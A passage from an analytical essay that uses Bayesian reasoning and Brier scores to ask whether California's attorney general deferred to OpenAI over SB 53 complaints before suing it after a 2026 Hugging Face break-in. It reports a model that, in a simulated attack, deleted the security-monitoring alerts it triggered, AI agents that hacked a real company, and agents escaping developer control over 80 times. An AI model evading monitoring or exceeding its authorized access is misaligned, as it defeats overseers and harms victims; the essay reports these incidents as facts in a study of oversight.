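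The accusation threshold was 80% under the earlier weighting, which treated a false accusation as worse than a missed deal. Because the threshold depends on that weighting, two people can agree on the probability of a deal and still disagree about whether to accuse. One may worry more about ruining an honest official's name, and the other about letting corruption continue. If they argue only about how likely a deal is, they may never find out that they disagree about which error is worse.

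The table below applies these costs to 1,000 cases with 30 deals. It assumes that a records request always reveals any existing deal.

| What the observer does | Cost |
|---|---|
| Makes an accusation in every case | 970 × 10 = 9,700 |
| Requests records in every case | 970 × 1 = 970 |
| Does nothing | 30 × 30 = 900 |
| Requests records in the 100 most suspicious cases | 80 × 1 + 10 × 30 = 380 |

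The suspicious observer always puts the probability of hidden coordination at 40%, which is above the accusation threshold, so she accuses in every case and has by far the largest loss. Trusting everyone leads to a much smaller loss, but it is still more than twice the loss from checking the 100 most suspicious cases.

Requests are less useful when agencies withhold the important documents. If a request would expose a real deal only half the time, it would prevent only half the expected loss, and the threshold would rise from about 3% to about 6%.

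### Forecasts of AI enforcement

Forecasts about AI enforcement could help compare suspicious and trusting observers, but there is too little evidence so far to show which group forecasts better. The European Commission has had the power to fine model developers for only four months and has announced no fines. Even hundreds of forecasts about fines in 2026 would amount to one or two independent tests, because a single delay could affect them all.

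Forecasts about early fines also cannot separate suspicious observers from trusting ones. Someone who suspects a secret deal and someone who blames a staff shortage would both predict no fine in the first four months, and both would score well. A better question would be about an event to which they assign different probabilities.

Bloomberg reported that the Commission could open formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic in December or January. Suppose a suspicious observer gives this a 20% chance and a trusting observer gives it 70%. If the Commission opens proceedings by the end of January, the suspicious observer's Brier score is 0.64 and the trusting observer's is 0.09. If it does not, their scores are 0.04 and 0.49.

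One outcome would be weak evidence, because even if 70% were exactly right, the suspicious observer would have a 30% chance of getting the better score. With five independent questions like this one, that chance would fall to about 16%. Regulators in different countries could provide more independent questions than the Commission alone.

Such questions test who is better at predicting what regulators do, not why they do it. To test beliefs about motives, forecasters could predict what the files will contain, for example by estimating the probability that the file on a dropped case will show an undisclosed promise if an inspector general or a court publishes it. The question would count only if the file were published, so agencies that kept their records closed would not make trusting observers look right.

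## A worked case: California and OpenAI in 2026

In February 2026, a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking California's new AI safety law. The state attorney general, Rob Bonta, took no visible action on the accusation, and nine months later he sued the company over something else. Following the case date by date shows what an observer could justifiably believe before knowing the outcome.

### October 2025: a public agreement

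OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and in 2025 it wanted to turn its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission. California Attorney General Rob Bonta could have objected, because his office supervises charities that hold assets in the state.

California's attorney general was openly critical of OpenAI at first. In early September, he and Delaware's attorney general, Kathleen Jennings, told OpenAI's board that the recent deaths of young chatbot users were "unacceptable," according to MLex (2025). Insurance Journal's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI's Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025) reports that he was "encouraged" by a talk later that month with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman.

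Bonta's office and OpenAI signed a *Memorandum of Understanding* (California Department of Justice, 2025) on 27 October. On safety questions, the new corporation's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' profits. A safety committee of the nonprofit's board can halt a release even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. In return, Bonta agreed not to object to the restructuring. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of the restructuring, counts 20 concessions across the California and Delaware agreements and considers the rule limiting what directors may consider the most important.

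Bonta thus promised a company not to use one of his powers, but the promise was public and covered a single transaction. The memorandum does not affect other cases, and in it the attorney general "expressly reserves all rights and waives none." Another clause rules out any further understandings, oral or otherwise, on the same subject. That clause is weak evidence against a secret deal, because it covers only the restructuring and officials who had made such a deal would have signed it too.

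The memorandum made private contact routine. Senior OpenAI staff must be available to meet the office every quarter, and members of a nonprofit board committee twice a year. If those six meetings were at least two weeks apart, about 23% of days would fall within two weeks after one. A decision soon after a meeting would therefore be weak evidence of coordination.

The agreement also gave Bonta a reason to be lenient even if he had promised nothing. If OpenAI neglected safety, his decision not to object would look like a mistake. The text mentions thousands of jobs and more than a billion dollars a year in benefits to California's economy, and OpenAI agreed to keep its headquarters in the state. California depends on OpenAI far less than Gary depended on US Steel, but an official might still hesitate to antagonize the company.

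Delaware finished its review a day later and did not object either, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). This is some evidence against a private favor from Bonta. The evidence would be stronger if the two offices had worked separately, but they had written to OpenAI's board together.

### February 2026: the complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

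California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. The largest AI developers must write, publish and follow their own frameworks for preventing catastrophic risks, which the law defines as incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage. They may not mislead the public about whether they follow these frameworks. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*).

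On 5 February, OpenAI published the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), its safety report on a new coding model. The model was the first that OpenAI treated as "High" risk in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, its policy for classifying dangerous abilities. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level but could not rule it out.

The Midas Project alleged that a High rating required safeguards against a model that deceives its developers, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities, and that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without them. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were needed only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It said the model had not shown this ability.

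As Nolan reported, OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had tried to clarify the wording in the system card. It also admitted that it had no definitive test of long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests and its own experts' judgment. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and did not find them ambiguous. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rules before the release.

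The system card contains evidence for both sides. The model completed 80% of OpenAI's simulated network attacks, compared with 53% for its predecessor, and OpenAI wrote that the model's results suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy." In one simulation it found a stray key, got into the security monitoring system and deleted the alerts its attack had triggered. But improved autonomy may still fall short of OpenAI's threshold, and testers had told the model to attack the simulated network. It also solved none of the challenges in an outside firm's test of multi-stage attacks.

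A court might also doubt the Midas Project's assumption that SB 53 made the Preparedness Framework binding. In May, OpenAI published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to meet the law's requirements, and Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*, described the older framework as a voluntary commitment.

These doubts reduce the chance of winning. Suppose there was an 80% chance that a court would treat the Preparedness Framework as binding, and a 50% chance that it would then accept the Midas Project's reading. If it preferred OpenAI's reading, the state would also have to prove long-range autonomy, with perhaps a 25% chance of success. Assuming that nobody disputed that the safeguards were missing, the chance of winning would be:

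0.8 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.25) = 50%

By suing, the state would risk an unfavorable first court ruling on SB 53 for a fine that OpenAI could easily afford. An honest attorney general's office could reasonably have waited for a clearer case.

The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws, including those on AI safety, but could not confirm or deny any investigation. The office was equally brief in April, when OpenAI complained to Bonta about Elon Musk's conduct toward the company. It said only that it was reviewing the letter, according to ArcaMax, so the short reply in February is not a sign of special treatment.

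### Five months without visible action

By 21 July, when OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, the allegation had been public for more than five months. Under the earlier formula, with a 24-month median, a regulator that was certain to act would still have an 86% chance of being silent, and one that acted on only a tenth of such cases would have a 99% chance. The silence should therefore barely have changed an observer's mind about how likely the regulator was to act.

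She had other reasons to wonder. The Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026) describes how more than 50 groups asked Bonta on 6 May to revisit the restructuring agreement in light of evidence from Musk's lawsuit against Altman. In June, the Florida Attorney General's Office announced the first lawsuit by a state against OpenAI, over ChatGPT's dangers to children and other users. Bonta had discussed similar harms with Altman nine months earlier and had not sued.

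That contrast fits deference to OpenAI, but it also fits a belief that negotiation would protect children sooner than a lawsuit. No such comparison is possible for the February allegation, because other states cannot enforce SB 53. In mid-July, an observer could justifiably have thought that Bonta's office had doubts about the Midas complaint or had not made it a priority, but she had little reason to think that the office had promised to ignore it.

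### How the break-in changed the case

Bonta later described the break-in as an attack by hundreds of AI agents that lasted about two and a half days. OpenAI learned of it only when Hugging Face contacted the company. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model.

Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, told Nolan that the model behind the attack "clearly has long-range autonomy." If the chance of proving autonomy rose from 25% to 95% and nothing else changed, the chance of winning would rise from 50% to 78%. But the 78% applies to a case about the newer models. The break-in is weak evidence of what GPT-5.3-Codex could do in February, so an observer who takes it as proof that the Midas Project was right all along is relying on hindsight.

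The break-in also changed the agenda. The February complaint concerned missing safeguards and had no identifiable victim, but the July attack drew worldwide attention and its victim reported it to the FBI. On 3 August, 15 state attorneys general wrote to Altman that OpenAI might have broken consumer protection and data privacy laws. They told the company to preserve its records and stop prompting models to attempt advanced attacks in internal tests (Iowa Department of Justice, 2026).

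California did not sign it, but this was weak additional evidence of favoritism. All 15 signatories were Republicans, Bonta is a Democrat, and state attorneys general often act in party groups.

In early September, Bonta announced a formal investigation. He said his office had been "engaged with this incident since the start," according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which summarizes a Politico report. If so, California was working on the case during the six weeks or so when it looked idle, but the only evidence outsiders have for this is Bonta's statement.

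### A second complaint under SB 53

On 14 September, Fortune reported a new allegation from the Midas Project that would be easier to check. OpenAI had said in its Frontier Governance Framework that it would give each new model a risk tier from one to three in four categories, including loss of control. According to Forlini, OpenAI had assigned no tiers in its reports on the June, July and September releases. The Midas Project said that the company had broken SB 53 at least three times that year.

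OpenAI again said it was confident that it complied. It argued that the Preparedness Framework remained the basis of its safety work and that the newer document explained how its practices matched legal requirements. Still, an official does not need to measure a model's autonomy to check whether a published report contains a tier. If California does not act on this complaint for years, legal uncertainty will become a less convincing explanation for its inaction under SB 53.

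### The subpoena and the lawsuit

Bonta served an investigative subpoena on 30 September. The California Department of Justice's announcement, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), describes an investigation of the Hugging Face incident and continued monitoring of the wider industry's compliance with state law. It does not make clear whether the office was also examining the SB 53 complaints.

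He sued on 16 November, 118 days after OpenAI disclosed the break-in. If the median time to a visible step is 24 months, even a regulator certain to act would have only about an 11% chance of taking one that soon, and a lawsuit is a much bigger step than most. The office can clearly move fast when a case is prominent enough.

The title page of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition law, which covers unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices, and a provision on public nuisances, which are harms to a community that officials can ask a court to stop. In the department's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), Bonta accused OpenAI of misleading and endangering the public by testing advanced models without enough safeguards or monitoring.

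Bonta also alleged that OpenAI had recently admitted to his office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The company had answered his subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted messages, according to the complaint, which CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) also quotes. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri said the company was engaging constructively with the office and that Bonta had singled it out for a problem every major lab had identified.

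Four days earlier, several nonprofits had used the same unfair competition law to sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI companies. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites incidents that involved Anthropic's models as well as OpenAI's. If Bonta were protecting OpenAI, an observer would not expect him to sue only OpenAI. Three weeks without a lawsuit against Anthropic is no reason to suspect that he has a deal with Anthropic.

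### Did California act on the February allegation?

There is no public sign that it did. The complaint's title page does not cite SB 53. Its opening pages are about the summer's tests and attacks and do not mention GPT-5.3-Codex.

A claim could still rest partly on SB 53 even if the title page does not cite it, because plaintiffs can use the unfair competition law to sue over a practice that another statute forbids. Bonta alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies," which is close to what SB 53 prohibits. His office could also bring a separate case about February. Even a regulator certain to act eventually on the allegation would have about a 75% chance of still being silent ten months after it.

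Bonta may have had good reasons to rely on older laws. According to Boone, he wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up the profits from them. That could cost the company far more than SB 53's fines. Using older laws also lets him avoid arguing about a new law with no precedents. A regulator with legal doubts would probably behave this way, as would one that wanted the strongest remedies.

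### What the lawsuit rules out

The lawsuit is strong evidence against a standing promise, a secret commitment not to act against OpenAI over safety. The table uses invented probabilities to show how an observer who starts with a 5% probability of such a promise would update. The starting probability is higher than the 2% in the earlier example because Bonta and OpenAI had already made one agreement and met regularly.

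| Date | New evidence | Probability with a standing promise | Probability without one | Probability of a promise afterward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 October 2025 | Starting point | | | 5% |
| 21 July 2026 | No visible action since February | 0.99 | 0.95 | 5.2% |
| 30 September 2026 | Investigation and subpoena | 0.40 | 0.70 | 3.0% |
| 16 November 2026 | Lawsuit | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.3% |

The investigation is only modest evidence against a promise, because even a corrupt official might have felt forced to investigate after such a famous incident. A lawsuit that publicly accuses the company of stonewalling is much harder to reconcile with a promise. An observer who started with a 20% probability that a promise existed would end at about 1.5%.

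A narrower promise to ignore only SB 53 would be more compatible with the lawsuit. If the lawsuit were half as likely under such a promise as without one, seeing it filed would lower a 2% suspicion only to about 1%. But it is hard to see why either side would want that promise. OpenAI would avoid fines of up to $1 million per violation but remain exposed to much larger claims, and the official would risk prison.

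There is much less evidence about why the office was quiet before July. Staff may have thought the Midas Project's reading would fail in court. The office may also have lacked people who could assess a model's autonomy. The complaint lists eight lawyers besides Bonta, so he could staff a major case by November, but that does not show he had technical experts in February. The memorandum lets him bill OpenAI for outside experts only when they review certain corporate changes, not the safety of a model.

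### Suspicion and its rival

A suspicious observer can still make a serious case that Bonta deferred to OpenAI. He accepted the company's commitments in a deal that included praise for its value to California's economy, which gave him a stake in the deal's success. Less than four months later, a watchdog alleged that OpenAI had broken its own safety rules. He gave no sign of pursuing the allegation, even after more than 50 groups asked him to reconsider the deal. Florida sued OpenAI before he did, 15 other states wrote to the company about the break-in before he announced an investigation, and his lawsuit appears to leave out the watchdog's allegation. On this view, he acted only when a scandal made inaction more embarrassing than admitting that the safeguards had failed.

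None of this requires a hidden agreement. If Bonta wanted to protect his own earlier decision, that is an agenda choice. If OpenAI's lobbying or promises of jobs made him reluctant, the case is closer to regulatory capture, though there is no public evidence that the company tried to influence how he handled the February complaint.

The innocent explanation is simpler. SB 53 was five weeks old, the allegation depended on an ambiguous phrase in a document OpenAI had written, and the fine would have been small. Bonta's office routinely declines to comment on investigations, and five months of silence is normal even for a regulator that later acts. Once there was a victim and clear evidence of harm, Bonta sued within four months. Other states also moved at different speeds on different issues. By November at least eight had sued OpenAI over ChatGPT, including Texas, as Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI,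 Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims* reports.

The innocent account is more probable, mainly because legal doubt and ordinary delay would have produced the same silence without anyone favoring OpenAI. But some deference before July is still quite possible, and two kinds of document could help settle the question. The memorandum requires OpenAI to work with the office on an agenda before their regular meetings. If an agenda from spring 2026 lists GPT-5.3-Codex, the office was pursuing the complaint in private. A staff memo from the same months would show whether anyone had assessed the legal claim. California's public records law exempts the office's investigation files, so the office may refuse to release either document, and a refusal would reveal little.

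How the lawsuit ends may be more revealing. If Bonta settles, the important clause will be the list of claims he gives up. A settlement that made OpenAI accept outside checks on its testing and left the SB 53 complaints open would fit the innocent account. A settlement that repeated the 2025 commitments and waived every SB 53 claim without explanation would be good reason to become more suspicious again.
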